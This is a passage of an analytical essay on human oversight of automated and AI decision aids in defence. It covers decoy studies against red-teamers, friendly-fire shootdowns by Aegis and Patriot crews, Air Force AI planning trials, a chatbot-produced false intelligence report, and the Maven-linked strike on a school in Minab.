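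The calculation also assumes that the opponent knows roughly how much review there is and cares about the average result. An opponent who needs only one success, or who wrongly believes that nobody is checking, may attack anyway. The defender has to estimate G and L from the opponent's point of view, which is difficult when the opponent's aim is political or military.

When deterrence works, hostile cases become rare, so reviewers are likely to miss more of them. If reviewers caught only 54%, as people did when searching luggage images for rare targets, they would have to examine over 18.5% of cases instead of 12.5% to maintain deterrence. But after a long period with few attacks, managers are likely to want less review. If they cut it, an opponent who notices can start attacking again.

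Randomness can also protect the operator's own checks. In *Position*, Fan and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could compare its map with its cameras at random moments, so that an opponent cannot predict when the driver will rely on the car without verification. They have not tested the idea. Random review also depends on people carrying it out during a working day, when they are tempted to skip cases that look harmless.

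### Deceiving the attacker

Attackers have limited time and attention too, and they rely on software to identify what they have found. In *The Tularosa study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues used decoys against professional red-teamers, whom organisations hire to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. The researchers describe it as the largest study of its kind on such professionals that they know of.

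*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports the main results, based on 123 of the 139 participants. Each participant spent a day attacking a copy of a simulated network with 50 real computers. For about half of them, the network also had 50 decoys, which answered scanning software almost as real computers would but could not be broken into. Some participants in each half read a warning that the network might contain deception.

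| Group | People | Successful attacks reported, on average | Detected attempts at one common attack on real machines, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The decoys reduced the average number of real machines that participants targeted from 32 to 23. Decoys combined with a warning worked best on several measures, while the warning alone had no statistically significant effect. The paper's pooled average of 1.4 successes for the two decoy groups is inconsistent with their separate averages of 2.3 and 1.9, so the exact size of the effect on successes is uncertain.

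In the decoy groups, 52% of the commands that named a particular machine named a decoy. Half of the machines on the network were decoys, so this is about what random choice would produce. Like the 39 false contacts around the missile, the decoys didn't have to be more attractive than the real machines, as long as people couldn't tell them apart.

Decoys also gave the defenders an unusually reliable alarm, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use one. Every participant who faced decoys set off an alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. An operator who receives such an alert has a much better reason to investigate than an operator who receives 55 flags an hour, only five of which are real.

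Participants who attacked without any warning often overrelied on their tools. A scan had listed the machine as vulnerable, and they went on believing it. Together they saw about 3,000 failure messages from one common attack, nearly three times as many as any other group. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think they kept retrying because they blamed themselves or their software.

The warning had mixed effects. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) assigns warned attackers more scepticism and a lower likelihood of engaging with decoys. In the study, warned participants set off their first decoy alert after 12 minutes, compared with 21 for those without a warning, and they aimed one popular attack tool at twice as many decoys. But only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the others. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that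 the warned participants went looking for the deception and wasted time on it. This fits one participant's account, although the researchers had also been prepared to count delay as a success for the decoys.

Some of the smaller effects may also be chance, because the researchers ran many comparisons and did not report the non-significant ones. Participants had one day, though more than half said such work usually takes a week or longer, and someone with more time might learn to recognise the decoys. No human defenders responded to the participants, who risked nothing by being caught. However, these decoys were simple, and commercial ones that let an attacker appear to succeed could waste more time.

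Suspicion was harmful even when it was justified. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that participants who believed in deception were more likely to express confusion, self-doubt and frustration. Some participants who were warned of deception but faced no decoys still blamed deception for their failures. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also dismissed several real machines as fake.

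## Air defence and the shooting down of friendly aircraft

Air defence crews have shared decisions with automated systems in combat since the 1980s, so they have the longest record of making such decisions under time pressure, with divided attention and against an enemy, all at once. An attacking aircraft can get five or six miles closer every minute. Friendly and civilian aircraft usually far outnumber the attackers, and software labels many of the contacts before anyone examines them.

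The record is also unusually detailed. The cruiser USS Vincennes taped what its consoles displayed and which buttons the operators pressed. After it shot down an airliner in 1988, investigators compared the tapes with the crew's memories and found that the two disagreed on some vital points.

Most of these systems use fixed rules rather than machine learning. Engineers and crews decide in advance which speeds, courses and positions mark a contact as a threat. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recalls learning from a contractor's engineer that the logic for the Patriot missile system's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the early 1970s. Accidents with such systems are good evidence of how people handle an automatic label that is sometimes wrong, but poor evidence of how often a modern learned classifier would be wrong.

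### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and military aircraft. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, and about 290 people died. The fullest account is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led.

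The ship's Aegis radar detected the aircraft at 47 nautical miles. The aircraft was sending a civilian identification code and climbing steadily inside a recognised air corridor. But one operator's console also displayed, briefly and only once, a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had aimed the identification equipment at the airport and needed to adjust it by hand to follow the aircraft, so the code may have come from a military plane on the ground.

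The operator announced that the contact was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else questioned the label. The ship sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship, although the tapes show that it was still climbing. A medical team that examined the case suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure of what is happening misperceive evidence that doesn't fit.

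The captain learned of the aircraft about four minutes before deciding to fire. For most of that time he was directing the gunboat battle with one gun out of action, and the ship had made a full-rudder turn at 30 knots. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off, partly because the aircraft was not emitting radar signals. He then had less than a minute to make the final decision, and the first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before he made it.

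The captain's adviser on air threats passed on the report of a descent without making the simple check of looking at his own console, which showed the altitude rising. He told investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. The captain had also moved his best air defence officer into the adviser's seat, which left that officer's usual post to someone less experienced and weakened another check on the reports.

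Senior commanders disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that an attacker could send a civilian code, fly in an air corridor, or attack from the airliner's actual height.

Crowe was right that an opponent can fake most of these signs, but his argument applies to almost any airliner that flies towards a warship and doesn't answer the radio. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one control centre in the region in one week that July. By the last minute, the captain's only new evidence of an attack was the reported descent, which a glance at the console would have shown to be false.

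### The Patriot losses of 2003

US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Nine were successful engagements against ballistic missiles. In the other two, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. Crews were allowed to fire at such a missile in self-defence. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. The Tornado was presumably one of these, because according to Hawley, the units involved in the F/A-18 loss were in automatic mode.

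The crew had little else to check the label against. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the coded radio query meant to identify friendly aircraft had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. It also found that air defence systems shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" with its own picture of the sky.

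After the Tornado loss, commanders kept launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before the system could fire. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor had no missile to hit, but its own seeker found the F/A-18.

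The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Commanders had added a human approval step, but the officer responsible for it did not realise that his order counted as approval. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the recommendation reflected hindsight bias, since the crew probably never knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

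Patriot crews had very little time to decide, as Army guidance from 2002 had warned would happen with ballistic missiles. But the causes of the shootdowns went back years. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and Hawley found that warnings about it never reached operator training. The Army's investigators described a culture of "trusting the system without question" and training built on "rote drills". According to an Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had weakened.

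### When approval is only a formality

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. The software will sometimes be wrong, and the operator can catch its errors only by knowing how it fails and what else is in the sky. An operator who knows neither can still authorise a launch but has no basis for refusing one.

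Suppose the software wrongly recommends firing on ten friendly aircraft during a war. A crew that approves every recommendation will fire on all ten, slightly later than the automatic mode would, while a crew that recognises eight of the errors will fire on two. Both crews satisfy a rule that a person must approve each launch. Hawley makes the same criticism of the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control", which in his experience could mean little more than having somebody sit at the console.

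Hawley wrote an unpublished paper in 1992 warning the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode. An Army investigator later told him that it had predicted everything that happened in 2003. Because the paper came before the events, it is stronger evidence than a later explanation would be, although the account of the investigator's praise comes from Hawley himself.

The argument fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18. In the F/A-18 case, more training might have reminded the battalion officer what "ready" would do, but separate commands for preparing and firing would have been a safer design. Hawley himself makes a related criticism, that the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. The Defense Science Board also listed the failure of the identification equipment first among the causes, which crew training would not have fixed.

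It is also unclear how much training would be enough. Hawley writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise such systems, and that it may be unreasonable to expect them to supervise reliably. If so, even a well-trained crew may approve shots without really checking them. The argument needs a measure of training that doesn't depend on whether the crew made a mistake, or every accident will seem to confirm it. One option is to count how often crews in exercises reject wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones.

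The Army added oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught operators to question the system's labels. But by 2017 it had not lengthened training much, and soldiers still left the job before they became truly proficient. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

He does not want people to approve every shot. When many ballistic missiles arrive together, operators who insist on controlling each engagement will be overwhelmed, and relying too little on automation could be as deadly as relying on it too much was in 2003.

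### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of one jet ejected before a missile destroyed it. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target, and both crews survived. The Navy released a heavily redacted report of its investigation in December 2025.

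The carrier group was under attack from the Houthi movement in Yemen, which had tried to hit Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. That night, the carrier group had struck targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected. Commanders hurriedly reassigned strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain.

Two systems should have shown the cruiser's crew where the friendly jets were. Link 16, a data network that ships and aircraft use to share positions, had been unreliable for weeks. According to Air Force Times, it was down for about three hours that evening and came back more than two hours before the firing. The identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which queries an aircraft's transponder, was also failing intermittently. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the shift that took over while the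 jets were returning did not know about the IFF fault.

The new shift saw the jets as "unknown" rather than friendly. People on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the crew took the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also reports that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and that a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

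The two launches came within about a minute of each other, which left little time to correct the first mistake before repeating it. The crew had much longer beforehand to deal with the causes, when someone could have told the new shift about the IFF fault at the handover or checked with the carrier that every jet had landed. Investigators found that the crew should have recognised the jets as friendly from several other pieces of information, and judged the captain's decision to fire neither reasonable nor prudent.

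Someone then radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The War Zone adds that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to stop. By then, both missiles were probably already in the air or spent, so a quicker order might not have saved the first jet. But the delay mattered for the other aircraft still returning, including a third Super Hornet that the cruiser had targeted but not fired on.

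The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people on the cruiser Gettysburg did not challenge the mistake strongly enough. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group it was defending. The Navy later found the IFF software problem across its surface fleet and has spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

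### Did the Navy keep people in control better than the Army?

Patriot and Aegis offer their crews much the same modes, but Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy used them differently. Army guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and the Army trained crews to trust it. The Navy had several qualified sailors examine a contact even when Aegis was in an automatic mode, and warned in its manuals that equipment could fail. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human.

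Vincennes fits the description only in part, because its crew relied too much on one display and too little on another. Their mistaken belief that the aircraft was an F-14 seems to have begun with a misleading code on a screen, and they believed one another instead of the correct altitude on their consoles. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, but the investigation doesn't support that. Aegis collected accurate data, but its designers never intended it to identify types of aircraft, and the contact's first label was "unidentified assumed hostile".

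The Gettysburg incident fits the comparison by Kahn and colleagues less well. Investigators criticised the ship's crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of its technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. Investigators had found much the same fault in Patriot crews, but the Navy had supposedly taught its sailors to be sceptical. Kahn and colleagues published their comparison a month before the incident.

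Navy doctrine may have made this kind of error easier to make. A 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warned that a missing IFF reply might mean broken equipment, and advised sending aircraft to look. But if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Under that rule, even a crew that distrusted its IFF equipment would treat a friendly jet as hostile if the equipment failed and there was no time to check. The manual was 33 years old by the time of the Gettysburg incident, and the rules may have changed.

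The comparison is therefore useful for describing what each service taught, but it does not explain its accidents well. The two services also had different jobs in these cases. Patriot crews in 2003 were defending mainly against ballistic missiles, which leave little time to examine the evidence, whereas the crew of Vincennes tracked the airliner for seven minutes. Both cruisers had information that could have cleared the aircraft, but the people deciding to fire did not use it. Putting more people between the software and the missile helps only if at least one of them looks at independent evidence and can make the others listen.

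### The losses of 2026

Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters in March 2026, early in the American war with Iran, as Toropin (2026) reports for AP in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. The US military said that the shootings were a mistake and that the crews ejected safely, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*.

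On 4 December, a US F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile attacks on ships and American forces. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, report the military's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. A US official told AP that American forces had fired on the jet. Two days later, Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, noted that it was still unclear whether anything had hit the jet directly and that the full investigation was continuing.

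None of these accounts contains evidence that AI or automatic classification contributed to the losses, and the F-16 case does not involve a ship or a ground battery. Friendly aircraft were flying close to real attacks in December, as they had been around Gettysburg, and people can make fatal mistakes in those conditions even when software plays no part. Investigators would need to establish what the crews' displays showed and what mode their weapons were in before anyone could compare these losses with those of 2003.

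### The decisions that nobody investigates

Investigators study accidents closely, but few people count the times when a crew correctly fired within seconds or correctly held fire, so it is hard to say how dangerous the systems are. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, a loss rate that can look very high or very low depending on what the two aircraft are compared with. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

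| Compared with | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 11 US engagements | 18% | How often a Patriot engagement was against a friendly aircraft |
| 41,000 coalition flights | 1 in 20,500 | How often a flight ended in a Patriot shooting the aircraft down |
| 1 million observations, as a round figure | 1 in 500,000 | How often observing a friendly aircraft led to its loss |

All three rates are correct. The 18% rate is high mainly because enemy missiles were rare, just as most flags are false when few contacts are hostile. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and still shot down two friendly aircraft, only 0.2% of engagements would have been against friendly aircraft. With only nine missiles, Patriot would have needed an error rate of less than one in 450,000 flights to bring that share below 1%. Two losses are also too few to estimate the error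 rate precisely. If the losses were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1 in 170,000 flights and 1 in 5,700.

Correct decisions to hold fire leave much less evidence. The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same airliner as Vincennes. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, the crew of Sides judged the airliner non-hostile and turned to other things seconds before Vincennes fired. The day before, USS Halsey had warned away a potentially threatening Iranian F-14. Both decisions were recorded only because an accident happened nearby. Crews in the Gulf must have made many similar decisions that went unrecorded.

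Without cases in which crews held fire, investigators can mistake a common condition for a cause. They found a faulty IFF system on Gettysburg, but the fault was present across the fleet, and most of the more than 30 Navy warships in the fighting did not shoot down a friendly jet. The fault probably made the accident possible, but to explain why it happened on Gettysburg, investigators need to know how often other crews had the same fault, poor handover or lack of joint training and still held fire.

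Rules that respond only to the latest accident can overcorrect. After an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, the Navy stressed to its captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait to be fired on. Vincennes was operating under those rules a year later. After the second Patriot loss in 2003, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so it is not known what harm the delay would have done.

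Patriot units also engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending in 2003. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The automatic mode in which a Patriot unit fired at the F/A-18 is designed to defend against such missiles, so a fair judgement of that mode has to count the people it protected as well as those it endangered.

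Exercises can provide some of the missing evidence, because the organisers know which contacts are friendly and can record every correct refusal as well as every mistake. This makes the errors Hawley describes in Patriot's operational tests important, even though nobody died. But testers choose difficult situations, so error rates in tests will probably be higher than in ordinary service. Navies and armies could correct for this by also recording a random sample of routine contacts, including what the software recommended, what the crew decided and what the aircraft turned out to be.

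## AI in battle planning, intelligence and targeting

Staff planning an attack usually have hours or days, while an air defence crew has seconds or minutes to judge a contact. The planners can therefore, in principle, check an AI aid's work before anyone fires. Whether they do depends largely on how commanders use the time the aid saves.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force began testing AI planning aids at two-week events in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). At the second event, six company teams and one Air Force team built software to pick the best available weapon for a target. According to the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the developers first watched crews do the job on their own. At the end, the organisers compared crews working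 alone with crews using the new tools.

Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force in the group that runs DASH, gave some results to the military news site The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). The software took about 8 seconds to produce ten plans, while the crew took 16 minutes to produce three. But he said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor when the sky was too cloudy for the sensor to work.

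These times measure how fast the software writes plans but leave out how long a crew then needs to choose one. Suppose a crew takes 90 seconds to check each plan and 70% of the plans are sound, a rate Henley mentions for one tool. A crew that accepts the first sound plan will decide in a little over two minutes on average. A crew that checks all ten to find the best will need about 15 minutes, only slightly less than the 16 minutes it took without the software.

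Crews can't check every plan when software produces thousands of them. Two companies' tools each wrote more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour. To read all of one tool's plans in that time, a crew would have less than 0.6 seconds for each. Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as the crews, so the extra plans included many bad ones.

The third event, later in 2025, set a harder task. American, Canadian and British operators worked with software from seven teams to produce courses of action, which are plans that set out which forces do what, in what order, to reach an aim. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software wrote plans in under a minute, and that 97% of those from the best tools were viable and tactically valid. Crews typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

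The comparison overstates the software's advantage because it compares the best tools with typical crews. If all seven teams' tools produced viable plans 85% of the time, and judges rated 20 plans from each, the best tool would score about 95% on average through luck alone. Picking the best tool cannot explain the whole gap between 97% and 48% unless the judges rated very few plans, but it could easily explain ten points of it. Henley gives neither the number of plans nor the average for all the tools.

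The scores also depend on what "viable" meant. The Air Force colonel who oversaw the work said the software considered risk, fuel, time limits, routes and the mix of forces. Much of that is arithmetic, which software should do better than a hurried crew. A plan could apparently count as viable without being ready to use, since an American lieutenant who took part called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions", a good start that still needed work.

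Weather had caused trouble in the second event, but it hardly tested the software in the third. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield manually. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show that the tools could now account for clouds.

Neither Henley nor the general mentions anyone trying to deceive the tools. An opponent could do so without access to the software, for instance by putting a decoy where the staff expects a missile launcher. The software might then write an otherwise sound plan for bombing the decoy. If it wrote ten plans from the same false location, all ten would fail, so having more plans to choose from would not help the crew.

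Even if deception did not affect the crews at all, an opponent would have to spoil about half of the plans from the best software tools before the crews produced a larger share of good ones. A fairer test would expose the crews and the software to the same deception and count how often each detected it.

The Air Force continued the series in 2026. In the round it announced in September, a Space Force member led a crew that worked with Air Force battle managers and software developers. Henley (2026) writes that the experiment again showed that such teams can greatly speed up an attack. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, describes government-owned software that runs competing companies' tools side by side, as well as data on the crew's workload, but gives no figures for speed or accuracy. Edwards also quotes an officer from the 57th Space Aggressor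 Squadron, which plays the enemy in training. The services therefore have people who could try to fool the tools, although Edwards does not describe them doing so.

### A false report in the proper format

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that an analyst had used AI to produce the intelligence report, which one of CNN's sources called "entirely false".

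Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined this with public information and secret signals intelligence, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

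The military was preparing to board the ship, with armed personnel getting ready and aircraft already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report, learned that AI had helped produce it and found the chatbot's mistake. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial or a government chatbot. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

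Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that this looks like a textbook case of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer without checking the cargo, but not the officials who read the report. As far as they knew, the report was an ordinary analyst's work, so they were trusting a colleague and a familiar format.

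Readers use the format to judge how much checking a claim has probably had. Suppose 95% of the claims in such reports are correct, but a chatbot reading cargo lists is right only 60% of the time. A reader who cannot tell where a claim came from will treat the chatbot's answer as 95% reliable. The second use of AI removed the signs that the first answer was rough without adding any evidence about the ship.

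The claim was also unlikely to begin with, because very few cargo lists include parts for a nuclear weapon. Most of a chatbot's alarms about such parts would therefore be false even if it rarely made mistakes, as with a medical test for a rare disease. The analyst may have had other reasons to suspect this ship, which would make the claim more likely, but a report of something so rare needs checking however confident its wording.

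Analysts made such mistakes before AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on. Defense One (2026) cites research from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong.

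Someone caught the error in time, which is also evidence that human review can work. But the reviewers acted late, and they had an unusually good reason to be careful because boarding a Chinese ship could have started a fight with a nuclear power. If the false report had led only to a routine search, it might never have been checked again. Officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking AI output, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

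None of the accounts suggests that an opponent contributed to the mistake. An opponent who wanted to cause a similar one could try planting a false cargo list where American analysts would find it, hoping that they and their software would rely on it.

### A thousand targets in a day

The US military plans and directs operations with the Maven Smart System, a program made by the software company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lists satellites, drones, data brokers and social media among Maven's sources. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them. Maven also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude.

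Attacks hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Reports differ on how much the language model Claude contributed. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Maven, with Claude built in, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

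An essay in War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure is not a measured review time. Several people can review different targets at once, and most of the work on a fixed target is done before the war. If ten teams had each worked 12 hours a day for three days, they would have had over 21 minutes per target. Judging how carefully the staff checked the targets would require knowing how many reviewers there were, how many hours they worked and what evidence they opened.

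When faster planning lets a staff attack more sites, the same error rate produces more wrong strikes. If 1% of the records in a target database are wrong, a staff that attacks 100 sites in a day will hit one wrong site on average, and a staff that attacks 1,000 will hit ten. To keep the average at one, the error rate would have to fall to 0.1%.

### The school in Minab

One of the sites hit on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two American cruise missiles killed 157 people there, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Other death tolls range from 156 to more than 180. The United States has not accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November, O'Connor reports. Most of what is known about the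 inquiry therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show finished walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the database that the military uses to choose targets. That database dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual updates. Other staff reviewed the building several times in the following years, but nobody corrected the record.

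*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that appeared in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the old label then passed into Maven, which included the school among its recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing such lists, and Maven reduced much of the work to minutes. The officials said that some people at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

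Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises a CNN report from July, in which three sources said that the Pentagon's targeting systems had marked some records of Iranian targets as out of date. Senior commanders approved strikes on some of those targets anyway. Two of the sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. If both reports are right, overreliance and underreliance contributed to the same mistake, because some staff relied on software for a check that it did not make, while their commanders ignored a correct warning from another part of the system.

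Several people normally review a target, including intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that confidence in the military label stayed high through all these stages. If five reviewers each have an independent, even chance of spotting a wrong label, only one wrong label in 32 will get past them all. But if all five read the same old record, the fifth will probably miss whatever the first missed, and their five approvals will make the label look much more reliable than it is.

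Central Command had also cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no one from the team examined the school. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Pentagon launched a wider civilian-harm programme in 2022 and ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. It is unclear whether a review by the team would have raised doubts in the Minab case.

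In March, Albergotti reported that former officials and others blamed people for the error and thought AI would probably not have made it. An internet search could have found the school, and software comparing old and new satellite images could have found the walls. The argument is persuasive about how the error began, because people made the label and failed to update it, but less so about why nobody caught it before the strike. Later accounts describe staff who expected Maven to do the checking.

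| Claim about Minab | What supports it |
|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | The UN mission's finding and unnamed US officials |
| Military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Unnamed officials' accounts of the unpublished inquiry |
| Maven recommended the site | Unnamed officials' accounts of the inquiry |
| Some staff relied on Maven too much | Unnamed officials' accounts; Palantir says there is no evidence of a fault in its software |
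| More time would have prevented the strike | Inference, which the failed reviews of earlier years weaken |
| Maven ordered the attack by itself | No published evidence |

Haste explains only part of the mistake. The people who reviewed the building between 2019 and 2026 also missed the change, even though they were not preparing for an attack within days. The rush before the war removed a last chance to notice the mistake.

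### Repairs to the system

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. The military also added more public information and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many errors they had missed.

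Maven still cannot correct the military's main database. If an analyst removes a school from one target list but nobody corrects the school's record in the database, the next staff to plan an attack will start with the same wrong label.

People will also need to examine the new flags. If few records are wrong, most flags will probably be false, as they are in air defence. Checking only the flagged records is still far easier than checking every record, so the flags would be an improvement. But they would not help much if commanders in a hurry approved the flagged targets anyway, as they reportedly did in February.

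### When software supplies the label

In Gaza, software reportedly created the labels, whereas people had created the wrong label at Minab years before. The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that early in the Gaza war, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system designed to identify Hamas targets, despite evidence that it made errors as much as 10% of the time. Keating cites this report to argue that human oversight is a weak protection. The Israeli military has denied that it uses AI to identify militants.

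If the report is accurate, human review added very little, as when a Patriot crew approves every launch the software recommends. To add more, reviewers would need evidence the software had not already used and enough time to examine it.

The error at Minab reportedly came from outdated information about a place, whereas Lavender reportedly made statistical judgements about people. Better data would have prevented the error at Minab. It would reduce errors by a system like Lavender but probably not eliminate them, because civilians can resemble fighters in the data, just as airliners can resemble bombers on radar.

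### What approval means

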